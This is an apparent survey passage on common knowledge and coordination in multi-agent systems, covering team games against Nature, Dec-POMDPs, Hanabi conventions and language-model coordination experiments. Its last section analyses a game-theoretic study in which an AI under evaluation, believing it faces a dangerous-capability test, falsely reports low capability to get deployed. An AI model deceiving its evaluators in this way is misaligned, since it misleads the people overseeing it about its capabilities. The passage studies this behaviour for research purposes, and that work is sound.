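Each press adds two links to the shortest chain that ends in a history with the alarm on. If we add a press of reset to every history in that chain, the alarm is now off in all of them. In the last history, the alarm was on before the new press, so the AI cannot tell whether that press was reset or toggle. This adds a link to a history in which it was toggle. There, the human cannot rule out that the alarm was off before the press and is now on, which adds the second link. However many presses there are, the chain still ends with the alarm on, so it never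 becomes common knowledge that the alarm is off.

The theorem is only about knowledge, since the game has no payoffs. In the story, the AI judges the human's mood by whether the human turned the alarm off knowingly. If the alarm was on, one press of reset leaves the AI unsure. After a second press, the AI sees the alarm stay off, which only reset can produce, so it knows that the human knows. The AI can then make its judgement without common knowledge. The missing levels of knowledge matter more when the human also tries to work out the AI's conclusion. Farestam and Gurov point out that an AI that can check only ten levels would find that all ten hold after five presses, and could wrongly treat the fact as common knowledge.

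An indicator light that always showed both agents whether the alarm was on would solve the problem, because no chain could lead from a history in which the alarm is off to one in which it is on. Letting the AI see which button the human presses would also work. After a reset, chains would lead only to other histories that end with a reset, and the alarm is off in all of them. Either solution requires the human and the AI to have common knowledge of the new arrangement.

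### Shared displays and simultaneous announcements

A shared display works because it gives every agent the same information at the same time. Halpern and Moses give the extreme case of processors whose knowledge depends only on a memory they all share, so that anything one of them knows is common knowledge. A public announcement has a similar effect if everyone knows that everyone is listening, but telling each agent the same thing privately does not.

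If a fact is common knowledge, every agent knows that it is, so every agent's information has to change at the moment the fact becomes common knowledge. A dashboard that agents check on their own schedules doesn't meet this condition, even if it never loses an update, because an agent that has just read it may not know whether the others have. Halpern and Moses conclude that practical distributed systems cannot, strictly speaking, attain new common knowledge by sending messages. They define weaker forms, which many real systems can attain, for agents that only need to act within a fixed time of one another or to act eventually.

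A designer can also build in common knowledge before the agents start. If all agents have the same schedule and a perfectly synchronised clock, then at five o'clock it is common knowledge that it is five o'clock, and they can act together without exchanging a message. If a crate may or may not be there, they still need a message. The designer then has to decide how much risk of an agent lifting alone is acceptable, have the sender transmit enough copies to meet that limit, and fix in advance which message triggers the lift. The sender can still use confirmations to decide when to stop sending copies, but the lift should not wait for them.

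In long-running systems, agents may not need common knowledge all the time. *Infinite games with finite knowledge gaps* (2014) studies teams that coordinate indefinitely with partial observations. Some of these games have a solution only if the players reach common knowledge of the state at a particular point. An algorithm can solve the game if the players are certain to regain common knowledge of the current state repeatedly, however play unfolds. A display that all agents occasionally see together can therefore make the designer's problem solvable, even if their views differ in between.

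## A team of agents that cannot communicate during play

The alarm clock belongs to a larger family of games in which a team of agents plays against Nature. Gurov, Goranko and Lundberg (2022), in *Knowledge-based strategies for multi-agent teams playing against Nature*, study how a designer can work out strategies for such a team in advance, when the agents share an objective but cannot communicate once play begins. A game of this kind consists of:

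- **Locations:** the situations the game can be in, one of which is the starting point. A location does not include what the agents remember.
- **Joint actions:** combinations of one action per agent. All agents act at once in each round.
- **Transitions:** rules for which locations can follow each location and joint action. If there are several, Nature picks one, and the model gives no probabilities for the choice.
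- **Observations:** a partition of the locations for each agent. The agent sees only which part of its partition contains the current location.
- **An objective:** usually to reach one of certain locations, or to stay within a safe set of them forever.

A joint strategy wins if it achieves the objective whatever Nature does. Every winning joint strategy is also a Nash equilibrium, because no agent can improve on guaranteed success.

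### Two robots and a cup of acid

In the running example, two robots have to lift a cup of acid. They start by grabbing it, and Nature decides whether their overall grip is good or bad. If both robots then squeeze the cup, the grip is good from then on. They win if they lift the cup together with a good grip, but if only one lifts, the acid spills and they lose. Only Robot 0 has a sensor that detects whether the grip is good, so Robot 1 cannot tell the locations "bad" and "good" apart.

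The next table shows each robot's first-order knowledge as the set of locations it cannot rule out.

| What has happened | Robot 0's knowledge | Robot 1's knowledge | What both should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grabbed, bad grip** | {bad} | {bad, good} | squeeze |
| **Grabbed, good grip** | {good} | {bad, good} | squeeze |
| **Grabbed, then squeezed** | {good} | {good} | lift |

Robot 1 has to squeeze after grabbing, because the grip may be bad. After squeezing, it knows that the grip is good and can lift. If the first grip was good, robot 0's knowledge is {good} both before and after squeezing, yet it must squeeze the first time and lift the second. To decide, it has to know whether robot 1 still considers a bad grip possible, which is second-order knowledge. More knowledge about the cup would not help. Robot 0 can then squeeze while robot 1 is unsure, and lift once robot 1 knows that the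 grip is good.

This strategy always produces the same three moves: grab, squeeze, lift. Robots that counted rounds could make these moves without sensors or reasoning about each other. Only robots that remember nothing except their knowledge states need second-order knowledge here.

### Building and updating knowledge states

Each agent begins by knowing the initial location. Suppose its knowledge state is the set s, it performs action a, and it then observes o, which is also a set of locations. Its new knowledge state is

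{l′ in o : l′ can follow some l in s if the agent does a, whatever the others do}

Here "whatever the others do" means the agent allows for every action its teammates could take. For example, if robot 1 squeezes when its knowledge is {bad, good} and still observes "bad or good", its knowledge becomes {good}, even though its observation is the same as before.

For a single agent, this rule is enough. If we replace the locations with knowledge states, we get a game in which the agent always knows where it is, and standard algorithms can solve it. Gurov and colleagues extend the method to teams in four stages:

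1. **Projection:** make a copy of the game for each agent that keeps only that agent's actions and observations. The other agents' choices now look like Nature's.
2. **Expansion:** in each copy, replace the locations with knowledge states.
3. **Composition:** combine the copies into one game, whose locations list one knowledge state per agent. Delete any combination whose knowledge states have no location in common, and any move that the original game does not allow.
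4. **Partition:** let each agent observe only its own knowledge state.

The result is another team game with partial observations. In the cup example, the location "good" has split into two. Robot 1's knowledge is {bad, good} in one and {good} in the other. Robot 0 observes {good} in both.

The designer can now apply the construction to the new game. Robot 0's knowledge states become sets of pairs, where each pair lists what each robot knows. After grabbing the cup with a good grip, robot 0 knows that the pair is ({good}, {bad, good}). After squeezing, it knows that the pair is ({good}, {good}), so it can tell the two situations apart. Each further application adds one level of knowledge about knowledge, and the designer stops at a chosen depth.

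### Searching for a strategy

In the expanded game, the designer looks for strategies in which each agent's action depends only on its own current knowledge state. After two applications, robot 0 has three knowledge states in which it might squeeze or lift, and robot 1 has two, so there are at most 2⁵ = 32 joint strategies to check.

For larger games, Gurov and colleagues suggest a shortcut. The designer first finds, for each agent separately, a strategy that reaches the goal if Nature and the other agents happen to cooperate. The designer then simulates these strategies together. If some play returns to an earlier combination of knowledge states without reaching the goal, the designer goes back and tries other strategies. Once the search succeeds, each agent receives the update rule and a table of knowledge states and actions, so it does not have to store the expanded game.

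A strategy that wins the expanded game always yields one that wins the original. If, for any two locations, at least one agent can tell them apart, the method also finds a winning strategy of the chosen depth whenever one exists, provided some agent can observe whether the team has reached its goal. Without that condition, the expanded game may contain plays that are impossible in the original, which can make a good strategy look like a losing one.

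The main obstacle is the number of combinations. One application can produce about 2^(locations × agents) of them, which is about a million for two agents and ten locations, and the next application can produce a number exponential in that.

The construction assumes that agents neither see one another's actions nor know one another's strategies. Seeing actions can determine whether a team can guarantee a win. Suppose Nature goes left or right, and only agent 1 sees which. To win, agent 1 must copy Nature, and agent 2 must then copy agent 1. If agent 2 sees agent 1's move, the team can always win. Otherwise no strategy guarantees a win, because agent 2's right choice depends on a move that Nature makes after the designer has chosen the strategies.

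*Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination* (Engesser, Bolander and colleagues, 2017) drops the assumption that a designer hands out the agents' strategies. In its example, Anne wants Bob to be able to enter her apartment while she is away. She could leave the key under the doormat for him, but she knows that he would not know it was there, so she cannot expect him to look. Her plan becomes acceptable if she also phones to tell him where it is, because he can then work out the rest himself. Unlike the team against Nature, these agents act one at a time and may communicate as part of the plan.

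### Why no algorithm solves every game

A designer who sets no limit on depth can try depth 1, then depth 2, and so on. This search can find a winning strategy if one exists at some depth, but it may never end if none exists. When two or more agents have perfect recall and no deadline, no algorithm can decide for every game whether the team has a winning strategy.

Dima and Ţiplea (2011), in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*, prove this by translating any Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with an unlimited tape, into a team game. Different plays of the game stand for different cells of the tape and for the gaps between neighbouring cells. Suppose the machine's head moves one cell to the right:

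1. In the play for the head's current cell, agent 1 has to choose the action that represents this move.
2. Agent 1 cannot tell this play from the one for the gap to the right, so it must choose the same action there.
3. In the play for the gap, agent 2 then has to repeat the action.
4. Agent 2 cannot tell the gap from the next cell, so it does the same in the play for that cell, which now contains the head.

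Requiring uniform strategies thus carries information from one possible play to the next without messages. The team can avoid an error forever exactly when the machine never halts. An algorithm that decides whether the team can do this would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do.

The plays form a chain like the one in the electronic mail game, with the two agents' uncertainties alternating, and the chain can grow without limit. According to *Infinite games with finite knowledge gaps*, undecidability proofs of this kind all involve players who need ever more levels of knowledge about each other as play continues. If the number of levels is fixed instead, a game with finitely many locations has only finitely many knowledge states and strategies, so a computer can check them all.

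Some games are decidable without such a limit. These include games where the agents form a hierarchy and each sees everything that the next one sees, as robot 0 and robot 1 do in the cup game. *Hierarchical Information and the Synthesis of Distributed Strategies* (Berwanger, Mathew and van den Bogaard, 2015) shows that such games remain decidable even if the order of the agents changes during play. Games with the recurring common knowledge of the state described earlier are also decidable. *Infinite games with finite knowledge gaps* shows that checking this condition is easy, but deciding whether the team can win when it holds is NEXPTIME-complete.

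### What a limit on depth loses

A limit on the depth of knowledge rules out strategies that need deeper knowledge, but some games have no such strategies. In the cup game, applying the construction a third time produces a game with the same structure as the second, so further levels add nothing. Gurov and colleagues leave open which games stabilise in this way.

Some winning strategies cannot be expressed with knowledge of any depth. In a variant of the cup game, the cup may have to be turned before the robots can lift it. The team can win if robot 1 waits for an extra round while robot 0 turns the cup if necessary, and both then lift. But this game is stable from the start, so knowledge of any depth adds nothing to what the robots observe, and they cannot tell the extra round from the one after it. A robot could tell the two rounds apart if it counted rounds. Robot 1 could also do so if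 it knew robot 0's strategy, because it would then know that the cup was ready after the extra round.

Failing to find a winning strategy with this method therefore does not show that the task is impossible. A small counter might solve it even if more reasoning about teammates does not.

### The probabilistic model

Most research on cooperating agents uses the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. As Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) define it in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a Dec-POMDP for m agents has a finite set of states, a starting state, a finite set of observations for each agent, and these functions:

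- **Transitions:** P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_m) is the probability of moving from state s to s′ when the agents take actions a₁ to a_m.
- **Observations:** O(o₁, …, o_m | a₁, …, a_m, s′) is the probability that the agents then observe o₁ to o_m.
- **Reward:** R(s, a₁, …, a_m) is a single score for the whole team.

An agent's policy assigns an action to every sequence of observations the agent might make, so the policy is a uniform strategy with perfect recall. The team looks for the joint policy with the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon.

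*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a one-step example. A victim is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door. Two rescuers each receive a private signal that is correct with probability 0.8, and each enters a door. The team scores 10 if both choose the victim's door and −10 if both choose the other, and it incurs a penalty if they split up.

| Penalty for splitting up | Both follow their signals | Both always enter the same fixed door |
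|---|---|---|
| **2** | 5.36 | 0 |
| **20** | −0.4 | 0 |

If both agents follow their signals, they are both right 64% of the time, both wrong 4% of the time and split up 32% of the time. Their expected score is therefore 6 minus 0.32 times the penalty for splitting up. Once the penalty exceeds 18.75, they do better by ignoring their signals.

A game against Nature cannot represent this trade-off. Both signals might be wrong, so no strategy guarantees a rescue, and the model does not rank strategies that don't guarantee a win. But it doesn't require anyone to estimate how often a sensor fails, and its objectives don't have to include a deadline.

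With a deadline, a Dec-POMDP can express the same guarantee if every possible transition has positive probability, reaching the goal earns 1 point, and the expected reward must be exactly 1. Without a deadline, the two models can give different results. For example, an agent that tosses a coin until it lands heads succeeds with probability 1, but it has no winning strategy if Nature may choose tails every time. Gurov and colleagues' model also explicitly represents what agents know about each other, which can help people understand why a strategy works. A Dec-POMDP policy need only specify an action for each observation history.

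### How hard Dec-POMDPs are

A fixed horizon makes the problem decidable, but the number of joint policies grows extremely fast as the horizon lengthens. With two agents, two actions and two possible observations per step, there are 16,384 joint policies for three steps, about a billion for four and about 5 × 10¹⁸ for five.

Bernstein and colleagues prove that deciding whether some joint policy reaches a given expected reward is NEXPTIME-complete for two or more agents and a horizon shorter than the number of states. The worst cases probably take doubly exponential time. The same problem for one agent is PSPACE-complete.

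The proof uses a puzzle in which tiles must cover a large square grid so that neighbouring tiles match. Nature picks two positions at random and shows one to each agent, and each agent names a tile for its own position. The team loses a point if the two answers could not belong to the same solution. Neither agent knows which position the other saw, so they can be sure of losing nothing only if both policies contain the same complete solution. Showing an agent its position bit by bit takes few steps, so a short game can encode an exponentially large puzzle.

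Garrido-Merchán explains why the problem is much harder with two agents than with one. A single agent can replace its history with a probability for each state. An agent with a teammate must also predict what the teammate will do, which depends on observations it has never seen. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, identify some problems with special structure that can be solved in polynomial time, but find that allowing communication does not improve the worst case in any class they study.

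### Problems solved in 2025 and 2026

Recent planners handle much larger problems by giving up the guarantee of an optimal policy or by assuming special structure. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (You, Schutz and colleagues, 2025) does both. It assumes that only the initial state is uncertain and that the results of actions and observations are deterministic from then on. Its planner, IDPP, holds all but one agent's policy fixed, finds that agent's best response, and repeats this for each agent in turn until the policies stop changing. The result is a Nash equilibrium, but not necessarily the best one.

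In one set of tests, two robots cross a road map on which some roads may be blocked. A robot must be at one end of a road to see whether it is blocked. It can also see where the other robot is, so it may infer from that robot's detour that a road is blocked. The next table compares IDPP with MCJESP, an earlier planner of the same type, and MAPPO, a method that learns from experience.

| States | Possible observations per robot | IDPP score (time) | MCJESP score (time) | MAPPO score |
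|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2,600** | 279 | 913 (2 s) | 874 (159 s) | 809 |
| **65,500** | 656 | 868 (15 s) | 744 (198 s) | 543 |
| **1.05 million** | 928 | 798 (571 s) | 460 (1,381 s) | 428 |
| **Over 10 million** | about 1,830 | 873 (1,707 s) | 531 (4,116 s) | 253 |

On the smallest map, another earlier planner scored 918, so IDPP had not found the best policy. A planner that guarantees an optimal policy ran out of memory on the same map with a horizon of only ten steps. You et al. warn that IDPP is unsuitable when actions or sensors are unreliable, as the rescuers' signals are.

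Researchers are still developing exact planners. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026), for example, presents one for teams that can communicate only some of the time.

Another approach, from *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026), limits each agent to a fixed number of memory states, which keeps the running time polynomial in the size of the problem and of the agents' memories. One test was Dec-Tiger, a standard problem in which two agents listen for a tiger behind one of two doors before choosing which to open. Over 100 steps, the team scored −123 with one memory state per agent, 120 with two, 145 with three and 152 with four.

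Two much larger standard problems, in which robots push boxes or explore Mars, needed hardly any memory. The number of states is therefore a poor guide to how much memory a team needs, and the paper calls for new tests that require it.

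## Knowing each other's strategies in Hanabi and in consensus

In the variant of the cup game, robot 1 could have told two rounds apart if it had known robot 0's strategy. Players of the cooperative card game Hanabi need this kind of knowledge throughout. They hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees every hand except their own. The team builds five stacks of cards, one per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each card in a stack scores a point, so the maximum is 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player points out all the cards of one colour or rank in another player's hand, which uses up one of a small supply of tokens. If a player plays a card out of order, the team loses one of its three lives, and the game ends when none are left.

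Because hints are scarce, players also infer information from one another's choices, which requires knowing something about how the others choose. Sierra Miranda and Studer use Hanabi to study how much players need to know about one another's strategies. In the uninformed models described earlier, no agent knows another's strategy, and in informed models all strategies are common knowledge. Sierra Miranda and Studer's model also covers the cases in between, such as when agent B knows agent A's strategy but A doesn't know that B does.

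### One hint, two cards

One example is a standard Hanabi tactic called the finesse, simplified here by ignoring colours. Players A, B and C take turns in that order. A sees that B's leftmost card is a 1, which B could play immediately, and that C has a 2. A could tell B about the 1, but A can do better by telling C about the 2, if B can work out from this that it has a 1. B then plays the 1 and C plays the 2, so a single hint gets two cards played.

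A follows this strategy:

- If B has a 1, tell C about the 2.
- If B doesn't have a 1, tell B so.

Suppose A tells C about the 2. If B knows A's strategy, B can conclude that it has a 1, because otherwise A would have given B a hint instead. If B doesn't know A's strategy, then for all B knows, A would have told C about the 2 whether or not B had a 1, so B learns nothing about its own hand.

A can choose this hint safely only if B knows A's strategy and A knows that B knows it. Otherwise, as far as A knows, B might learn nothing and not play the 1. C doesn't need to know anyone's strategy, because it has been told about the 2 and will see B play the 1.

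### Recording who knows whose strategy

Sierra Miranda and Studer record this knowledge in an "information perspective", a set of sequences of agents. The sequence *ba* means that B knows A's strategy, and *aba* means that A knows that B knows A's strategy. Every agent knows its own strategy.

| Information perspective | Does B learn that it has a 1? | Does A know in advance that B will learn this? |
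|---|---|---|
| **Empty** | no | no |
| **{ba}** | yes | no |
| **{ba, aba}** | yes | yes |

An empty set gives an uninformed model, and the set of all possible sequences gives an informed one.

A state in this model consists of the agents' strategies, an information perspective and the history of play. An agent considers another state possible if the agent's observations and the strategies it knows are the same in both states, and the other state's history fits those strategies. The other state's information perspective must also contain everything the agent knows about who knows whose strategy, but it may contain more.

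Because of this last condition, an agent that doesn't know a strategy cannot rule out states in which it does know that strategy. B can therefore be unaware that it doesn't know something, which is impossible when equivalence classes define knowledge. Sierra Miranda and Studer prove that this difference disappears when all strategies are common knowledge.

The model is less useful when agents make mistakes. If A departs from a strategy that B knows, the actual history no longer fits what B knows, and B considers no state possible. B then "knows" every statement, including false ones, by the definition of knowledge. A designer who expects partners to make mistakes needs a different model of what an agent concludes from an unexpected move.

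### Agreeing on one bit

In the binary consensus problem, two agents each start with a 0 or a 1 and have to agree on one of their starting values. Sierra Miranda and Studer require the chosen value to be common knowledge. They consider a case in which one agent starts with 0 and the other with 1, and reliable messages have made this common knowledge. One of the agents, A, then chooses either the smaller or the larger value as its output, but doesn't announce its choice. Suppose A's strategy is to choose the smaller value, so it outputs 0.

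1. If B doesn't know A's strategy, B cannot rule out that A chose the larger value, so B doesn't know that the output is 0.
2. If A doesn't know that B knows A's strategy, A cannot rule out the situation in step 1. A therefore doesn't know that B knows the output.
3. If B doesn't know that A knows that B knows A's strategy, B cannot rule out the situation in step 2, and so on.

Each missing level of knowledge about A's strategy thus removes a level of knowledge about the output, so the output is not common knowledge unless the strategy is. If the strategy is common knowledge, A chooses the smaller value in every state reachable from the actual one, so the output is common knowledge too. The chain resembles the one in the electronic mail game, except that here every message arrives and the uncertainty is about how A decides.

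The result depends on A's silence, since A could also make the output common knowledge by announcing it publicly. It also depends on the strict definition of agreement. If the agents only had to output the same number, B would only need to know A's strategy and copy it.

Sierra Miranda and Studer also show that an algorithm can check any statement in their language that doesn't mention common knowledge, such as "A knows that B will know that it has a 1". An information perspective may be infinite, but a statement that nests "knows that" k times depends only on sequences of at most k + 2 agents. It also refers only to a fixed number of moves ahead, and the game has finitely many positions and actions, so the algorithm has finitely many cases to check. For statements about common knowledge, sequences of every length can matter, and it is an open question whether such an algorithm exists.

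### Conventions that agents learn in private

Most learning agents come to know each other's strategies through self-play, or training with copies of themselves. The copies adapt to each other's habits until they act as if their strategies were common knowledge. But many habits work equally well. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to make a partner play its leftmost card. Such a habit is a convention in the philosopher David Lewis's sense, which *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) summarises as a self-sustaining regularity that settles a coordination problem with several possible solutions. A partner that trained separately will probably have settled on a different convention.

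According to *Evaluating and Modelling Hanabi-Playing Agents* (2017), early Hanabi research avoided this problem by assuming that all agents played the same strategy, agreed in advance. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), Hu, Lerer and colleagues dropped this assumption. They defined zero-shot coordination as the problem of cooperating with new partners without practicing together, and asked which training method independent developers should agree on if they cannot agree on strategies.

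Their example is a game with ten levers, in which two strangers score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, but nothing distinguishes these from one another, so two separately trained agents match only one time in nine. They would do better to pull the tenth lever. Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, finds this solution by randomly relabelling equivalent options for each agent during training. In symbols, it looks for the joint policy (π₁, π₂) that maximises

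the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ

where J is the expected score and a symmetry is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues relabelled the colours. They trained twelve two-player teams with each method, then compared their scores with those of mixed pairs.

| Training method | Average score with training partner | Average score with separately trained partners |
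|---|---|---|
| **Self-play** | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| **Other-play** | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| **Self-play, also predicting which cards are playable** | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| **Other-play, also predicting which cards are playable** | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In one mismatch, a self-play agent hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Other-play doesn't rule out all such conventions, because relabelling the colours cannot prevent an agent from using a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", as one agent did.

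Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play with an other-play agent and a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent.

Other-play is also an equilibrium, but between developers choosing training methods. If one developer uses it and the agents have no shared labels to rely on, the other developer cannot do better with a different method. The developers need to know each other's training method, but not each other's strategies in advance.

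Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) have since achieved even better results with a much simpler change, described in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*. They increased the bonus that a standard learning method gives agents for acting randomly during training. They proved that, in an idealised version of the method, a large enough bonus leads every training run to the same policy, which treats equivalent options alike. After training, the agents choose their most probable action. In two-player Hanabi, the larger bonus raised the average score with agents from other runs from 15.45 to 24.45, while the average with training partners barely changed, from 24.51 to 24.48. In four-player games, it raised the average score with agents from other runs from 0.31 to 24.10. But in Yokai, another cooperative card game, the gap between scores with training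 partners and scores with other agents closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

### Language models as partners

Language models can play Hanabi without special training, and their training data may already include descriptions of how people play. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models in teams of two to five, with ten games for each team size. A minimal prompt described the current position. A richer one added strategy advice, a list of what each card could still be, and an instruction to estimate probabilities. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points, while experienced human players score about 18 to 23. When four of the best models had to track the possibilities themselves, using notes from their previous turn, their averages fell by 1.2 to 3.7 points.

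Ramesh and colleagues also tested teams that mixed two models. In this note-keeping setting, teams of Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok-3-mini scored between the two, and their scores did not collapse as they did in mixed teams of self-play agents. This evidence is limited because it comes from one pair of models, both much weaker than those of late 2026.

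In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), Hayler, Chirra and colleagues used simpler games to find out why language models fail to coordinate. In one, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess scores 10 points and a wrong one −10. Alice can signal by switching a light on or off, which loses no points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. If they have no agreed code, using the light gives Bob a 50% chance of guessing correctly and an average score of 0, while removing the wall guarantees 5.

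Many models chose the light anyway. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro recognised that any code would be arbitrary, but still decided that "on" naturally meant "cat". GPT-5.2 decided that it naturally meant "dog". Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy didn't help. After this instruction, GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. Otherwise it turned the light on whether it saw a cat or a dog, so Bob learned nothing. Sharing a model therefore doesn't guarantee that agents know each other's strategies.

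Newer models were not consistently better. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall much less often than GPT-5.2. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove it more often.

### Programs that follow published conventions

Human Hanabi players can coordinate with strangers by agreeing to follow a published set of conventions. The best-known conventions come from a community called the H-group. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can also coordinate with strangers. They asked coding agents, which are language models that can write and run programs, to spend up to two hours writing a program that could play Hanabi with independently written partners. The agents could test their program with copies of itself or with other partners they wrote, but they had no access to programs from other sessions. Some agents also received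 the H-group's beginner conventions.

Each model produced six programs in separate sessions. Chirra and colleagues paired these programs with one another, with bots from the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) trained on more than 147,000 human games, and with Will-Hanabi, a bot that a community member wrote to follow the H-group's conventions. The table gives average scores in two-player games, counting a game as 0 if the team lost all its lives.

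| Agent | Copy of itself | Same method, separate run | Bots trained on human games | Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-play, small randomness bonus** | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| **Self-play, large randomness bonus** | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| **Off-belief learning** | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| **Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions supplied** | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
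| **Claude Fable 5.1, H-group conventions** | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| **GPT-6 Astra, no conventions supplied** | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| **GPT-6 Astra, H-group conventions** | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| **Hybrid of GPT-6 Astra and self-play** | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

Off-belief learning first trains agents to interpret past moves only by their literal meaning, and in later stages lets them infer more from moves.

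The large randomness bonus almost eliminates the gap between separate runs, but the resulting agents still do badly with outside partners. Their shared training method leads them to the same convention, which a partner that learned from people hasn't learned. High scores between runs of the same method are therefore weak evidence that an agent can work with unfamiliar partners.

Supplying published conventions helped most with Will-Hanabi, which follows them. It didn't clearly help with the bots trained on human games, since the people in those games may have followed other conventions. The programs written without supplied conventions also did much better with Will-Hanabi than the self-play agents did. One likely reason is that the language models had already learned some of the conventions. Chirra and colleagues tested four models on recalling the conventions, and they scored between 83%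 and 89%.

The hybrid is a neural network that learns by self-play and is penalized when its moves differ from those of a program that follows the conventions. Paired with Will-Hanabi, it scored higher than the 21.05 that Will-Hanabi scores with a copy of itself.

Chirra and colleagues also counted finesses in three-player games. Opportunities arose on less than 0.5% of turns, and self-play agents never used them. Without supplied conventions, GPT-6 Astra's programs gave the required hint in 0.35% of cases, and their partners never completed the move. With the conventions, the programs gave the hint in 43% of cases and completed the finesse in 32%. The hybrids completed it in 45% to 55% of cases, depending on the model.

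This matches Sierra Miranda and Studer's analysis, in which the finesse depends on A knowing that B will interpret the hint correctly. But three-player self-play teams scored well without using any finesses, averaging 24.66, because their private conventions conveyed the information in other ways.

### What developers have to share

Two agents that follow the same private convention can be in equilibrium, since neither gains by abandoning it alone. But an equilibrium check takes the partner's strategy as given, so it can't show whether an agent will work with unfamiliar partners. When agents come from different developers, someone has to arrange for them to know each other's strategies.

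Publishing a set of conventions is one way to do this, but each agent also has to know that its partner follows them. Chirra and colleagues provided this knowledge by telling the coding agents that all their partners would receive the same conventions. In the finesse, this supplies *aba* as well as *ba*. Deployed agents would need some equivalent, such as a reliable declaration of the protocol version each one follows.

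The agents must also be able to follow the conventions. Programs written by GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, averaged 13.82 when playing with copies of themselves if Luna received no conventions, but only 1.54 if it did. More capable models still need the right objective. When Chirra and colleagues asked models to maximise only their self-play scores in the cooking game Overcooked V2, the more capable models wrote programs with a larger gap between their scores in self-play and with separately written partners.

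Developers who cannot agree on detailed conventions could agree on general principles instead. Hayler and colleagues gave agents a short text advising them to avoid any signalling code that had an equivalent alternative. In the cat and dog game, the models then consistently removed the wall. Across nine small games, the text reduced coordination failures in six for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But it made agents too cautious in games where they could have established a code during play.

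Some agents can now learn a partner's strategy without an agreed code. In one Overcooked V2 kitchen, partners must work out what each other's signals mean from whether their deliveries are correct. Separately trained agents using earlier methods averaged at most 7 points there, while programs that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote separately averaged 172. Learning this way requires clear feedback and room for error, and in Hanabi the third misplayed card ends the game.

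## An AI agent that is mistaken about its evaluation

Hanabi players may be unsure of each other's conventions, but they all know the rules and how the team scores. An AI agent being evaluated may be wrong about both. In *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025) study an example in which a human tests whether an AI is honest, but the AI believes it is being tested for dangerous capabilities.

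### The honesty test and the capability test

The AI's capability is high with probability 0.1 and low with probability 0.9. The AI observes its capability and reports it, truthfully or not, as high or low. The human then decides whether to deploy the AI. The AI scores 1 if it is deployed and −1 if not. The human sees and wants different things in the real game than in the game the AI believes it is playing.

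| | Honesty test (real) | Capability test (what the AI believes) |
|---|---|---|
| **What the human sees** | the AI's capability and its report | only the report |
| **Human's score for deploying** | 1 if the report is true, −5 if it is false | 1 if capability is low, −5 if it is high |
| **Human's score for not deploying** | 0 | 0 |

In the honesty test, the human can check the AI's report and does best to deploy the AI only if the report is true. The AI then does best to tell the truth, so the human always deploys it and both score 1. In another Nash equilibrium, the AI always lies because the human would refuse to deploy it even if it told the truth. Sequential equilibrium excludes this case because the human's refusal is an empty threat.

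In the capability test, telling the truth is not an equilibrium, because the human would then deploy the AI only after a report of low, and a high-capability AI would gain by lying. In one equilibrium, the AI always reports low, and the human deploys it only if it reports low. The human learns nothing from the report, but deploying still yields 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on average, which is better than the 0 from not deploying. (If the probability of high capability were above 1/6, the human would do better not to deploy.) In this equilibrium, the AI expects a score of 1.

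Now suppose each side plays its strategy for the game it believes it is in. The AI always reports low, and the human deploys the AI only if the report is true.

| Capability | Probability | Report | Human's decision | AI's score | Human's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 0.9 | low (true) | deploy | 1 | 1 |
| **High** | 0.1 | low (false) | do not deploy | −1 | 0 |

The AI's expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the human's is 0.9. Each would have scored 1 if the AI had been honest. As Foxabbott and colleagues point out, this outcome is not a Nash equilibrium of either game. In the honesty test, the AI would gain by telling the truth, and in the capability test, the human cannot follow this strategy without seeing the AI's capability.

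The human loses 0.1 despite being right about everything, including the AI's mistake. Explaining the test to the AI would recover the loss, since the AI would then report truthfully. But the human would learn only that the AI is honest when it knows that its honesty determines whether it is deployed.

### Influence diagrams

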